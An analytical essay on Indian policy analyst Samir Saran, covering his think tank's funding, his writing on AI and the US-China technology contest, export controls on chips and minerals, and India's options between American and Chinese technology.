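# Samir Saran on AI and technology in the rivalry between the United States and China

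## Samir Saran and the technology contest he writes about

Samir Saran is an Indian policy analyst who writes on technology, foreign policy and climate. He is president of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi, and curator of the Raisina Dialogue, India's main foreign-policy conference. Much of his work concerns the contest between the United States and China over chips, data, digital platforms and artificial intelligence, and the choices it leaves to countries like India, which buy most of this technology from abroad. (Shyam Saran, a former Indian foreign secretary who writes on similar subjects, is a different person.)

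### Career and books

Saran has a degree in electrical engineering from the Manipal Institute of Technology, a master's in media studies from the London School of Economics and a doctorate from the Global Sustainability Institute in Britain, according to his biography at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank. He worked in petrochemicals, power, telecoms, retail and media for Reliance Industries, India's largest conglomerate, before joining ORF, where he ran outreach and business development as vice president and later became president.

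His influence comes at least as much from the meetings he runs as from what he publishes. He founded CyFy, ORF's conference on cybersecurity and internet governance, which was in its third year in 2015 (Digital Watch, *Cyfy 2015*). In 2022 it had 150 speakers from 37 countries (Lokmat Times, *ORF's 3-day conference kickstarts in New Delhi*, 2022). He also sat on the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international panel that proposed rules for how states should behave online, such as not interfering with the internet's core infrastructure. The commission launched in February 2017, published its final report in November 2019, and has been inactive since the end of 2021 (HCSS, *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*).

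The Raisina Dialogue is by far the largest of these. ORF and India's Ministry of External Affairs started it in 2016, according to ORF's *Raisina Dialogue Conference Booklet* for the third edition, and the ministry is still a partner. *Raisina Dialogue 2026* (2026), a government press release from the High Commission of India, Colombo, said that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would be the opening speaker at the March 2026 meeting and that around 2,700 people from 110 countries were expected. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, later put attendance at over 3,000, from 120 countries. Technology was one of the six themes. Saran is also founder and president of the Raisina Policy Institute Foundation, the separate body that now administers the event.

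His first book was *India's Climate Change Identity* (2016). *Pax Sinica* (2019, with Akhil Deo) is about China's rise. *The New World Disorder and the Indian Imperative* (2020, with the politician Shashi Tharoor) covers the weakening of international institutions, and *GeoTechnoGraphy* (2025, with Anirban Sarma) covers power and identity in a digital age. He also edited *Raisina Chronicles* (2024), a collection of speeches and essays from the conference, with Jaishankar, the serving foreign minister.

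### Who pays, and who advises whom

ORF, which describes itself as independent, has had ties to Reliance since it was founded. The Caravan's *Readiness and Reliance* (2019) traces them to the late 1980s, when Reliance's founder, Dhirubhai Ambani, wanted a newspaper to answer hostile coverage in the *Indian Express*. His family bought a struggling business weekly and turned it into the *Observer of Business and Politics*, and Ambani soon made R.K. Mishra, a man he trusted, its editor. Mishra founded ORF in 1990. Two Reliance executives are ORF trustees today: the chief executive of the Reliance Foundation, who is ORF's honorary treasurer, and the chief of staff in the Reliance chairman's office.

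Reliance gave the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) 225 million rupees (about $2.7 million) between April 2024 and March 2025, according to ORF's *Domestic contributions received*. That was 61% of the 370 million rupees ORF received from all donors in India. ORF's *Foreign contributions received* lists another 185 million rupees from abroad for the same twelve months, so Reliance provided about 41% of all declared contributions. The company's support in rupees has hardly changed since the year to March 2017, when it gave 213 million.

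| Donor, April 2024 to March 2025 | Million rupees | Share of declared total |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries | 225 | 41% |
| Aramco's Indian subsidiary | 85 | 15% |
| Gates Foundation | 42 | 8% |
| US State Department | 22 | 4% |
| Microsoft, Google and Facebook together | 17 | 3% |
| India's Ministry of External Affairs | 16 | 3% |

The amount listed for India's foreign ministry understates its importance, because the ministry mostly gives the Raisina Dialogue prestige and access, and the separate Raisina foundation keeps its own accounts. It is still a little surprising that the U.S. State Department gave ORF more that year than India's foreign ministry did.

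ORF has also received Chinese money. During the border stand-off in Ladakh, Singh (2020) reported in *ORF too got China fund* that the Chinese consulate in Kolkata had given ORF 17.6 million rupees in 2016 and 2017. Huawei's Indian subsidiary gave one million rupees in late 2016. ORF's lists of foreign donors from April 2019 to March 2026 include no Chinese state body.

The Asia Group's profile *Samir Saran* lists him as a Senior Advisor who provides "strategic advice across sectors" and co-leads the firm's partnership with ORF on US–India questions. The Asia Group is a Washington consultancy co-founded by Kurt Campbell, who later ran Asia policy in the Biden White House. It paid ORF about five million rupees between April 2019 and February 2020. The profile is undated and seems to be some years old, because it still lists Saran as serving on the cyberspace commission. His ORF biography does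 not mention the firm, so he may have left the post.

Reliance would benefit from a close technology partnership between India and the United States. Facebook and Google both bought stakes in its digital arm, Jio Platforms, in 2020, and in August 2025 Reliance announced AI ventures with the same two companies. Readers should know this when Saran recommends such a partnership, and should then consider the reasons he gives, since none of this proves that a donor shaped his argument.

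### The technology stack

The technology stack is the chain that runs from an AI application down to the minerals used to make its chips. If a bank in Mumbai answers its customers with a chatbot, for example, the chatbot is the application, and it sends each question to an AI model that the bank rents over the internet. The model runs on specialised chips in a cloud company's data centre. A few firms design such chips, fewer can manufacture them, and all of those manufacturers depend on refined minerals and the same small group of toolmakers. Every layer needs the ones beneath it, so a government that can withhold a lower layer has power over everything built on it.

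China leads at the bottom, in rare earths, the metals that go into high-performance magnets and some chipmaking equipment. It mines well over half of the world's supply and refines roughly nine-tenths. Other countries have ore but lack refineries, which are dirty, slow to build and hard to run at a profit against Chinese prices.

Chips are the layer where no single country is self-sufficient. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the processors that train and run AI, and they also sell most of the software used to design chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips. South Korean firms dominate production of the fast memory that sits beside the processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits. Chinese companies, led by Huawei, design capable chips, but China cannot buy ASML's best machines, so it makes fewer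 and weaker processors.

Data centres turn chips into computing power, where the American lead is very large. Adam Segal directs the digital policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance as of May 2025, and China 15%. GPUs are the graphics processors on which AI runs, and a cluster is a large number of them working together. All other countries, including the European Union's members, the Gulf states and India, share the remaining 10%. But China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and data centres need a great deal of it.

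Cloud services rent out this computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than half of the world market, while Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent dominate China's. The gap between the two countries is narrower in AI models. Segal counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe, though these counts are a poor measure of quality. The most capable models are American, but Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. American platforms lead in applications across most of the world, and Chinese ones lead inside China. TikTok is the main exception.

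People matter at every layer, and according to Segal, China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. He also stresses how much of the American position depends on private companies. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, whereas private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. He warns that in a dispute over tax or content rules, these companies could, on their own initiative, cut a weaker state off from data, computing power or models.

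### Controls and counter-controls, 2019 to 2025

The United States first used the stack as a weapon on a large scale against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which meant American firms needed a licence to supply it. Huawei could still buy chips from TSMC in Taiwan, so in 2020 Washington extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American software or tools. Practically every advanced factory uses some, so TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei. The foreign direct product rule, as this is known, lets the United States block sales of goods that never enter its territory.

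On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration extended its controls from one company to all of China. It barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it stopped American citizens from helping advanced Chinese chip factories. Nvidia then designed slower versions of its chips that fell just under the limits. When the administration tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia responded with an even weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the administration extended the controls to the fast memory that AI processors need.

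As a next step, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other arms-embargoed states could buy none. All other countries, including India, faced a national ceiling equal to roughly 50,000 top-end processors over three years, with procedures for qualifying for more. The rule showed India that Washington did not count it among its closest technology partners, despite years of official talk about partnership. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and did not issue a general replacement.

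China responded with controls on raw materials. It had already required export licences for gallium and germanium, two chipmaking metals, in 2023, and had banned their sale to the United States in December 2024. In April 2025, after President Trump's tariffs, it also required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets containing them. Within weeks Ford and Suzuki had halted some production because they lacked parts. In October Beijing claimed authority over foreign-made goods with even traces of Chinese rare earths, using the approach of the American foreign direct product rule against the United States. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and China suspended the October measures for a year but kept the April licensing requirements.

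American policy on chips was loosening in the same months. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip, for a 25% share. By the end of 2025, buyers in third countries had seen the United States introduce an access rule and withdraw it in four months. They had also seen China, the main target of the controls, win better terms by bargaining with minerals.

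### Where India stands

India has no comparable leverage, but it has other strengths. It has about a fifth of the world's chip-design engineers, by its government's estimate, and most large American chip companies run design centres in Bengaluru or Hyderabad. India also has more internet users than any country except China, and unlike China it lets American platforms compete for them.

India's most original asset is its digital public infrastructure. The state provides basic digital services with open technical standards, and private companies build on them. Aadhaar, the identity system, covers well over a billion people. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), launched in 2016, lets customers of different banks pay each other instantly by phone, and in August 2025 it passed 20 billion payments in a month. India offers this model to other developing countries as an alternative to American corporate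 platforms and Chinese state-backed ones. But two apps controlled by American companies, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, carry about four-fifths of UPI payments.

India depends even more on foreign technology further down the stack. It has no factory for advanced chips. The Tata group is building a plant in Gujarat with a Taiwanese partner, but it will make types of chip that were leading-edge around 2011, which are useful for cars and appliances but not for AI. The processors in Indian data centres are overwhelmingly American designs made in Taiwan. The biggest cloud suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Indian companies mostly build on foreign models. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about $1.25 billion over five years that subsidises computing power and Indian-made models. That is a little over 1% of what private investors put into American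 AI in 2024 alone.

Segal places India among the "middle AI powers" that hope to gain an edge in some part of the stack and to profit more from spreading AI through their economies than from inventing it. He doubts they can control a whole national stack. In his account, followers never catch up if frontier models continue to need huge amounts of energy, chips and capital and AI begins to speed up its own development.

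In July 2025, this dependence disrupted the work of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49%. Within days of the European Union sanctioning Nayara, Microsoft cut off the company's access to its own email and documents. Nayara said that neither Indian nor American law required this and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the service about a week later.

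## His account of technology as national power

Saran starts from the premise that technology carries the rules of the place that made it. A country that conducts its politics and trade on foreign platforms also imports foreign ideas about speech, privacy and the reach of the state, and it has little say in changing them. He therefore counts companies as powers alongside governments. This account explains a good deal about social media but much less about chips and minerals, which governments have used against each other directly.

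### What "geotechnography" means

Saran and Anirban Sarma, a digital-policy researcher at ORF, built their 2025 book *GeoTechnoGraphy* around the idea that geography, technology and society now act on each other. Reviewers quote the book's definition of its title word differently. Albuquerque and Fritz (2025), in *Power and Territory in the Digital Age*, quote it as "a coalition between geography, technology, and society", while Doszpodné Polgár (2026), in *Navigating the Nexus*, and the Indian site Brhat write "collision". "Collision" seems the better word because most of the book's examples are conflicts.

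The authors still treat geography as important, although the term could suggest that technology has replaced it. In their opening lines, which Albuquerque and Fritz quote, they write that "to argue for the end of geography would be laughable" while people still fight so fiercely over land. In their view, people stay attached to places and go online as members of "cloud societies", communities that are based in a particular country but argue, recruit and campaign over the internet. A local grievance can thus become a worldwide one, and the worldwide reaction can then change politics at home.

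Donald Trump's first election victory is one of Saran and Sarma's main examples. *The New Power Map*, an extract from the book, puts his following just before the vote at over nineteen million on Twitter and eighteen million on Facebook, so each provocative message reached a huge audience that passed it on. But they think his feel for places that had lost their factories decided the election, and they ask whether he would have won if his campaign had "not linked people to place". This is thin evidence, since plenty of losing campaigns also link people to place.

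Ordinary geopolitics explains power through land, resources and sea routes, with states as the main players. Geotechnography adds users and the companies that own the channels through which people talk and trade. Saran and Sarma (2025), in *2 experts on the 'design flaws' in today's era*, describe "a three-way contest" between governments, corporations and citizens, which has damaged the early hope of an equal internet most of all.

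Techno-nationalism is the narrower idea that technology is a national asset, to be built at home and withheld from rivals. Borah (2025) describes a version of it as Indian policy, in which New Delhi promotes home-built technology through its self-reliance campaign and the India Semiconductor Mission, and works with the United States and Japan toward that goal. *The Rise of Techno-Nationalism*, from the American think tank New America, gives a more hostile definition of the term, as a school of thought in which world politics is mainly a contest between a Chinese and an American model of innovation, and national security overrides other aims, such as free expression.

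Saran and Sarma want markets to deliver new technology under "light-touch regulations", and recommend neither version. They say they are no more in favour of "big gov" than of big tech. They share one wish with the techno-nationalists, that countries become producers of technology instead of remaining markets for other people's.

### The four "design flaws"

Saran and Sarma trace most of the trouble in digital societies to four "design flaws". One concerns values. American social media companies developed under the First Amendment, which gives speech unusually strong protection, and they carried its assumptions into countries that limit speech more tightly. As a result, Saran and Sarma write, these platforms "institutionalized the right to offend".

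Another concerns citizenship. Cloud providers, online shops and social networks now supply services that people need to take part in public life, yet they often ignore local law. The paper gives two examples from India. In 2023 the government accused Twitter of repeatedly breaking national laws and refusing to remove harmful content. In 2024 WhatsApp threatened to leave India if the government made it break the encryption that keeps messages private.

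They also object that some places invent technology, others regulate it, and the rest have to live with the results. Institutions in the United States produced 61 significant AI models in 2023, compared with 21 in the European Union and 15 in China, while Europe wrote the first full AI law and the strictest data-protection rules. Principles presented as "universal" or "trustworthy" therefore come from a small part of the rich world. The remaining flaw is that a country can adopt a service long before it has the institutions to govern it. In 2016, Thailand temporarily banned motorcycle ride-hailing because it lacked a legal framework for it. Nigeria suspended Twitter for seven months from June 2021, after the company deleted a post by the president.

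Some of these cases fit the argument badly. WhatsApp protected Indian citizens' private messages from the Indian state when it refused to break its encryption, so it is hard to see how this undermined both governments and citizens, as the authors claim. Nigeria imposed its ban two days after the deletion, and West Africa's regional court ruled the ban unlawful in 2022. The ban looks more like the act of an angry government than of one that lacked the means to regulate.

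The only reference to China in the four flaws is the number 15. The powers that matter there are the United States as inventor and the European Union as regulator. The book discusses Chinese censorship elsewhere, and Doszpodné Polgár reports that its authors call AI "a core driver of contemporary geopolitics". Still, none of its eight chapter titles, which Bhattacharji Rose lists in *GeoTechnography*, mentions chips or the American contest with China.

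### What the reviewers objected to

Albuquerque and Fritz, two Brazilian scholars of international relations, make the most damaging criticism. They argue that big technology companies owe their strength to past decisions by states, which funded them and created the conditions in which they grew. The apparent struggle between governments and companies is therefore partly a struggle among governments. The American controls on Huawei support this argument. Washington's leverage came from American chip software and tools, made by firms that had grown through decades of military orders and public research funding. The US government used these companies as instruments, and several of them lost sales as a result.

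Doszpodné Polgár, a Hungarian economist, recommends the book but finds that it dwells on harm and could have looked further at good practice. The authors do favour one success, India's digital public infrastructure, which they credit with giving smaller companies a fair chance against the giants. That success is real but partial, because two American-controlled apps handle much of India's payment traffic.

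In *An 'Unputdownable' Guide to Digital Power*, a review in the newspaper *Kashmir Reader*, Qadri admires the book but objects to its reliance on Samuel Huntington, the American political scientist who predicted a clash of civilisations. Qadri fears that loyalty to like-minded groups across borders could end in ethnic violence, and thinks the book underplays this danger. Qadri also takes "geotechnography" to mean that geographical barriers are losing their importance, which is close to the reading the book calls laughable. Brhat interprets the term correctly, and draws from the book a case for letting each state design rules that suit its own culture and institutions. That advice is risky because governments, not their citizens, usually decide what the national culture permits.

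Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance, endorsed the book, but it does not obviously reflect ORF's connection with the company. Saran and Sarma accuse big technology companies of "amassing ill-gotten empires of personal data", and two of the biggest, Google and Facebook, are Reliance's partners.

### American companies and Chinese companies

Saran's talk *Technology, Order and Disorder* was about platforms that anyone can use and no single country can control. He gave it at *Frontier Rules*, a conference held in Canberra on 14 and 15 June 2022 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. According to the institute's summary, he contrasted lightly regulated American companies with Chinese ones that operate "in the service of the country", and said that both have drawbacks for other nations.

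A country that depends on a lightly regulated American platform is subject to decisions by executives it did not choose and can barely influence, while one that depends on a Chinese platform is exposed to a foreign government. Saran could object to both without thinking them equally bad, and his writing on China is much harsher than the comparison suggests.

*Xi Dreams* (2018), an ORF paper Saran wrote with the researcher Akhil Deo, explains how Chinese companies come to serve the state. They write that Xi Jinping required almost every commercial venture to include Communist Party members and gave those members a say in management and investment. The state also chose which technologies to pursue. Under its "Made in China 2025" plan, it aimed to lead in advanced manufacturing, including robotics, artificial intelligence and genomics, and to move whole supply chains to the Chinese mainland.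 It planned to do this through easy credit, public purchasing rules that favoured domestic suppliers, and trade barriers. Saran and Deo also expected an "Orwellian" social credit system that would use AI to track citizens' behaviour in minute detail.

The industrial half of this account has proved accurate. China became the largest maker of electric cars and batteries, and its companies publish the strongest open-weight AI models. The social credit system, however, was a patchwork of blacklists and company records, most of which used no AI, although the Chinese police built formidable surveillance by other means. The claim that companies just serve the party was also too simple, because the state has had to rein them in. In November 2020 Beijing stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, days after Ma had publicly criticised China's financial regulators.

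*Pax Sinica*, which Saran and Deo published in 2019, treats technology as part of a larger argument about China's ambitions. *Shifting Strands in the Global Balance of Power* (Kewalramani, 2020) reports its thesis as being that Chinese foreign policy under Xi has aimed at "remaking the international order in its image". Rakesh Sood, a former Indian ambassador and ORF fellow, explained what this meant for technology in a review, *The interplay between China, the United States, and India* (Observer Research Foundation, 2019). He wrote that the United States had set the technical standards and made most of the rules because it had led industry for nearly a century. He added that China was now pulling ahead in fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, facial recognition, quantum computing and other fields, and that the trade war had become a technology war.

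Huawei's lead in 5G did not protect the company once TSMC had to stop making its chips. Leadership in the upper layers of the technology stack is fragile when a rival controls the lower ones, and an account of power based on platforms and standards tends to leave this out. Saran and Deo's book advised India to engage with global governance and support a rules-based economic order, but Sood questioned whether this could counter China without economic and military strength behind it. Anita Inder Singh, in *India's China destiny*, complained that Saran and Deo seemed to take New Delhi's claims about its growing world role at face value.

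Saran mainly criticized the Chinese state in 2018 and 2019, but by 2025 he was mainly criticizing American companies. One reason for the shift may be that India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020, after the fighting in Ladakh. By the time *GeoTechnoGraphy* appeared, the foreign platforms that Indians used every day were nearly all American.

### AI and the "technological leviathans"

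Saran's fullest statement on AI as a source of power is *AI, democracy and the global order* (Muñiz and Saran, 2023), which dates from May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4. He wrote it with Manuel Muñiz, a Spanish scholar and provost of IE University. They begin by criticising diplomats for treating technology as a specialist subject for energy, finance or defence ministries, as climate policy had once been treated. They want governments to approach technology as they now approach climate, as a subject that involves foreign policy and many other areas.

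Their reason is that AI will change where power comes from, who has it and how they use it. It gives armed forces new ways to attack and defend, and opens new areas of conflict in cyberspace and outer space. It also concentrates the gains from economic growth in some regions, industries and firms and deprives others of them. A country that misses out on these gains first loses income, and later cannot pay for the technology that would let it catch up.

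AI also changes rulers' power over people. Surveillance already collects far more information than any police force can read. Advanced AI can process it, and can help a government or company shape what people believe before they think of resisting. Muñiz and Saran call the result "technological leviathans", after the all-powerful sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's political theory. These are "all-knowing states and corporations" that can steer and repress citizens' behaviour, at home and across borders. Muñiz and Saran were already grouping corporations with states two years before *GeoTechnoGraphy*. But a company usually cannot arrest the users it manipulates, and the most frightening cases are those in which a government has the company's data.

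They propose several international agreements in response, including a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, and rules for offensive operations by autonomous software in cyberspace. They also call for a common approach to regulating AI among democracies and a global charter of digital rights. India has been one of the obstacles to the weapons treaty. In December 2023, it was one of four countries that voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

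Muñiz and Saran also want new trade rules, because unrestricted exports of certain technologies can help governments suppress dissent and greatly strengthen their armed forces. They do not say which technologies or which governments. The article does not mention chips or the Biden administration's decision seven months earlier to bar sales of advanced AI chips to China.

The omission matters because the countries that make the technology will normally draw up the list. A strict rule against tools of repression could have applied to India, where Amnesty International found the Israeli spyware Pegasus on journalists' phones in 2021. The American diffusion rule of January 2025 did restrict exports to India, on other grounds. The article's principle is reasonable, but India would have little control over how others applied it.

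The authors argue that the West should bring India in early. They write that its partnerships with India "could make or break" this kind of diplomacy, because the way India regulates AI will determine how billions of people use it. They ask for "reasonable accommodation" of differing cultures and economic interests. By 2025 Saran sounded less hopeful. European laws and a Council of Europe treaty on AI had partly established the common democratic approach he had recommended in 2023, but he and Sarma objected that it served the countries that wrote it.

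### Gates, walls and split stacks

The term "split stacks" refers to the division of the world's technology into an American and a Chinese system that work poorly together or shut each other out. Saran predicted something similar early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Order at the gates*, published by the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) on 27 April 2020, he wrote that a move from the global village to "gated globalisation" appeared inevitable. He expected countries to deal mostly with politically and economically familiar partners, and digitisation to speed up this shift. ORF published a second article on gated globalisation the same day, about supply chains, by Saran and the politician Jayant Sinha.

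A gate is a better image than a split because there can be many gated groups, and their members can let in some goods and keep out others. In these writings, Saran does not work out which layers of technology would end up behind gates. He treats data mainly as something that companies take from users and governments use to watch them, and he says little about hardware. In a 2025 foreword for ORF, however, he argues for a close technology partnership with the United States.

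In *Chips, Code, and Control*, a June brief for the Institute for Security and Development Policy in Stockholm, Abhivardhan and Panda (2026) take up the question he left open. They argue that the technology contest has split in two. Governments can control chips, which are physical objects that pass through factories, ports and customs, but data, talent, code and AI models "are harder to contain". Although export controls slow the training of the largest models, developers can respond with more efficient methods, smaller specialised models and open-source designs. So a country could join an American-led group on chip security while quietly running parts of its economy on Chinese cloud services.

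This is right about code that has already been published but too sweeping about the rest, and the brief itself supplies some of the counter-evidence. Abhivardhan and Panda warn that a foreign platform can change its terms, make its model perform worse or disconnect its customers' software, and so cripple a country's digital economy without any physical embargo. They also want allied governments to restrict transfers of model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work, which would be pointless if nobody could contain them. Governments can restrict talent too, as the American rules of October 2022 did when they stopped US citizens from helping advanced Chinese chip factories. The controls on chips, meanwhile, have been looser since President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200 to China.

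Whether a supplier can withdraw a technology after delivery matters more than whether it is hardware or software. A company that rents a model over the internet depends on the supplier every day. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer or the developer's government decides, as long as it has chips to run it on. If it is cut off, it loses only future versions. Albuquerque and Fritz saw the importance of this in early 2025, when they wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how openly available code could outperform far better-funded closed models.

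American companies have since used Chinese models in the United States. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said that the company relied a lot on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from China's Alibaba, and praised it as good, fast and cheap. Choices like this are evidence against a clean split between American and Chinese technology stacks, because they make Chinese models part of the American stack.

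They are weaker evidence that models will stay outside government control. The US government cannot recall a model that companies have already copied, but it could refuse to buy from anyone who uses it. A company that sells to both the government and the public might then have to run two models for the same product.

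## His case on India's choice between American and Chinese technology

A company like Airbnb can run American and Chinese AI models side by side and switch when prices change. A government cannot switch as easily, because it approves mobile networks that last for decades and signs agreements on who may receive sensitive goods. Saran has said for years that nobody will make India choose sides. In two of his most direct texts on technology, he has also called for a much closer partnership with the United States. Whether these positions are compatible depends on what avoiding a choice means.

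### What avoiding a choice can mean

Digital non-alignment can mean keeping an equal distance from both powers. IT for Change, an Indian advocacy group, argues for this in *India Should Aim for a Digital Non-Alignment*, written after Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019. The group treats the United States and China as two digital superpowers and wants India to be a client of neither. On this view, India should be as wary of American cloud services as of Chinese telephone networks.

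It can also mean alignment by choice, where India sides with one power when their interests match and declines to when they don't. In early 2019 the retired American general David Petraeus told a panel that countries such as India had to decide. Jaishankar, who became foreign minister that May, replied that India should take a side, "our side", according to Tewari in *Choices for India*. Saran's co-author Shashi Tharoor claims credit for the term "multi-alignment", which means joining different groups of countries for different purposes.

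The most expensive version is to build an alternative supply, at home or with partners, that is large enough for a country to manage if either power cuts it off.

Saran mostly argues for alignment by choice. He gives some support to an alternative supply, especially in digital services and rules, and almost none to keeping an equal distance from the United States and China.

### The 2023 proposal

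Saran published his most detailed plan in *Foreign Policy* in June 2023, as Modi prepared to meet President Biden in Washington. In *India and the U.S. can together make tech more accessible to all*, Saran (2023) warned that "techno-authoritarians are on the march" and that the democracies of the Indo-Pacific would have to resist them together. The two governments' initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) had begun work that January. He wanted Modi and Biden to go further and personally back a strategic technology partnership.

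Saran wanted Washington first to clear the backlog of Indian visa applications. In 2021, Indians had received 74% of H-1B visas, the main American permit for skilled foreign workers. He thought the two workforces complemented each other, because the United States produced more PhDs in science and engineering while India produced more graduates with bachelor's degrees. He also proposed programmes to bring investors and entrepreneurs together.

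For mobile networks, he favoured open radio access networks, or O-RAN. An operator usually buys its radio equipment from one supplier, whose parts work properly only with each other. O-RAN uses published interfaces, so the operator can combine parts from several companies and does not need a large supplier like Huawei. India was a leader in testing this equipment, and American officials were keen on it. By then India had moved away from Huawei. Pant, Saran's colleague at ORF, attributed the shift mainly to Chinese aggression on the border, and partly to India's growing technology partnerships with the West.

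Saran also wanted India and the United States to write technical standards together, which would lower costs for their companies as they competed with firms from authoritarian states. He argued that networks should depend on trusted vendors "headquartered in states that operate under the rule of law", and that the two countries should make a joint offer to the global south, with shared research, hardware manufacturing and perhaps pooled funds for large investments.

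Saran's plan would have India side with the United States. He mentions China only as Huawei's home country, but he almost certainly means China when he writes of techno-authoritarians. He does not discuss what India would risk by relying on American suppliers, and he never mentions AI by name, although GPT-4 had been released three months earlier. His language of democracy also obscures India's own record. India shut down the internet more often than any other country in 2023, so a consistent campaign against digital authoritarianism would have embarrassed India.

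### TRUST and the 2025 foreword

Trump and Modi launched iCET's successor, TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology), in February 2025. Elie Alhajjar describes it in a chapter of Kuehn and Nandi's *Shaping U.S.-India AI Cooperation* (2025), a collection from ORF. The main promise on AI was a roadmap for expanding India's computing power with data centres and advanced processors, under shared safeguards. The governments also pledged to align their export controls. Adopting Washington's controls could limit India's freedom to decide whom it supplies.

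Relations soon worsened. By June, Arun K. Singh, a former Indian ambassador to Washington, described them as buffeted between "TRUST, Tariffs, and Trump" (Singh 2025, *TRUST and Tariffs*, Carnegie India). In August the United States raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50%, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. In September Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, nearly the opposite of what Saran had asked for in 2023.

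Saran's foreword to the ORF collection dates from that same September. He writes that "deepening this alliance between two of the world's biggest democracies is imperative" in a world where chips, algorithms and data centres are shaping power. He does not mention tariffs or visas. "Alliance" is an unusual word for an Indian strategist. Tharoor (2025) had explained a month earlier, in a Mumbai lecture titled *India and The New World Order*, that India does not "call anybody allies yet" because it has no treaty alliances.

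Forewords are usually positive, and this one celebrated the work of ten Indian and ten American fellows at the end of a year-long programme, so the noun may be just a courtesy. "Imperative" is harder to explain that way, because nobody who believed India should keep an equal distance from the United States and China would have written it.

### Did his view change?

Saran argued against a forced choice both before and after the 2023 plan. In July 2019 he told the World Economic Forum (2019) that technology was straining relations between India and the United States. He said it would be naive to expect a government of over a billion people to leave its democracy and its services sector to distant technology companies. But he was just as impatient with the Indian government for avoiding a position on data rules at the World Trade Organization and the G20. In the fuller version, ThePrint's *Global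 digital economy will take off without India*, he warns India not to confuse "strategic autonomy" with "strategic ambiguity", and advises it to define its core interests and find partners who can help secure them.

*The New World Disorder and the Indian Imperative*, his 2020 book with Tharoor, is about who writes the world's rules. Beijing wants Asia to recognise its superiority, as neighbouring states once did by paying tribute, while Washington wants rules "infused with American norms and power structures" (Tharoor and Saran, in *An extract from 'The New World Disorder And The Indian Imperative'*). Saran and Tharoor argue that no state can now impose its vision on everyone, because power over technology, finance and trade has spread too widely.

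Jamir's *Review* (2020), published on E-International Relations, summarises how they apply this to the internet. American ideas about markets shaped the internet at first. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, China led a campaign for state control. The authors think India can help write new rules because it is a non-Western democracy with an open market. Jamir finds that they are too optimistic about India and say too little about its treatment of minorities. The book argues for Indian leadership but gives little guidance on whose network to buy.

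Saran (2022) was bluntest at the World Policy Conference on 9 December 2022, where he said "Making us choose sides, is not going to work with us" and "do not expect us to stand in the corner of Uncle Sam". In the same answer, he accused China of wanting "a multipolar world, but a unipolar Asia", and said a very good outcome for India would be a partnership with France, the European Union and the United States to prevent that. He did not suggest a partnership with China against American dominance. He also thought China might already have peaked, which looks wrong in AI, where Chinese companies now publish the best open-weight models.

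In May 2023, Saran told Manuel Muñiz in an interview for IE Insights, a Spanish university's publication, that Europeans he had met in Berlin "wanted US and China, not US or China". He called Europe perhaps the most consequential actor as seen from New Delhi, and said India and Brussels would have to create a "third way" in digital rules to "moderate the mercantilist urges in Washington and the authoritarian urges of China" (IE Insights' *Samir Saran on India's Role in the Global Order* (2023)). The *Foreign Policy* article, published four weeks later, described the partnership with the United States as the crucial one.

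This has more to do with his audience than with a change of mind, though he was not simply flattering his hosts. At the 2022 conference he had told his European colleagues that Europe was "the weak link" against China, because it would not give up selling cars and handbags there. In all these texts he opposes Chinese dominance of Asia and wants Western help without taking orders from the West. He leaves out his complaints about American technology companies when he writes about the partnership with Washington, but returns to them in *GeoTechnoGraphy*.

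In New Zealand in December 2025, three months after the foreword, he described India as a third kind of large power, a credible partner for countries wary of both American dominance and Chinese expansion. Asia Media Centre's *Dr Samir Saran* (2025) reports his view that ties between Indian and American societies have often outlasted diplomatic tensions and sanctions such as the 50% tariff. This helps explain why he could praise the alliance at such a bad moment.

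### Do both suppliers carry costs?

Saran never lays out his argument for alignment by choice in one place, but it depends on three premises: technology from both the United States and China has drawbacks for India, India has bargaining power, and India can be a partner without being obedient.

The obvious objection is that the downsides of relying on American and Chinese technology are very unequal. Saran himself points to roughly 100,000 Indian and Chinese troops facing each other in the Himalayas. The United States has no territorial dispute with India. On this view, a supplier that might fight a war with India should not be grouped with one that might raise its prices.

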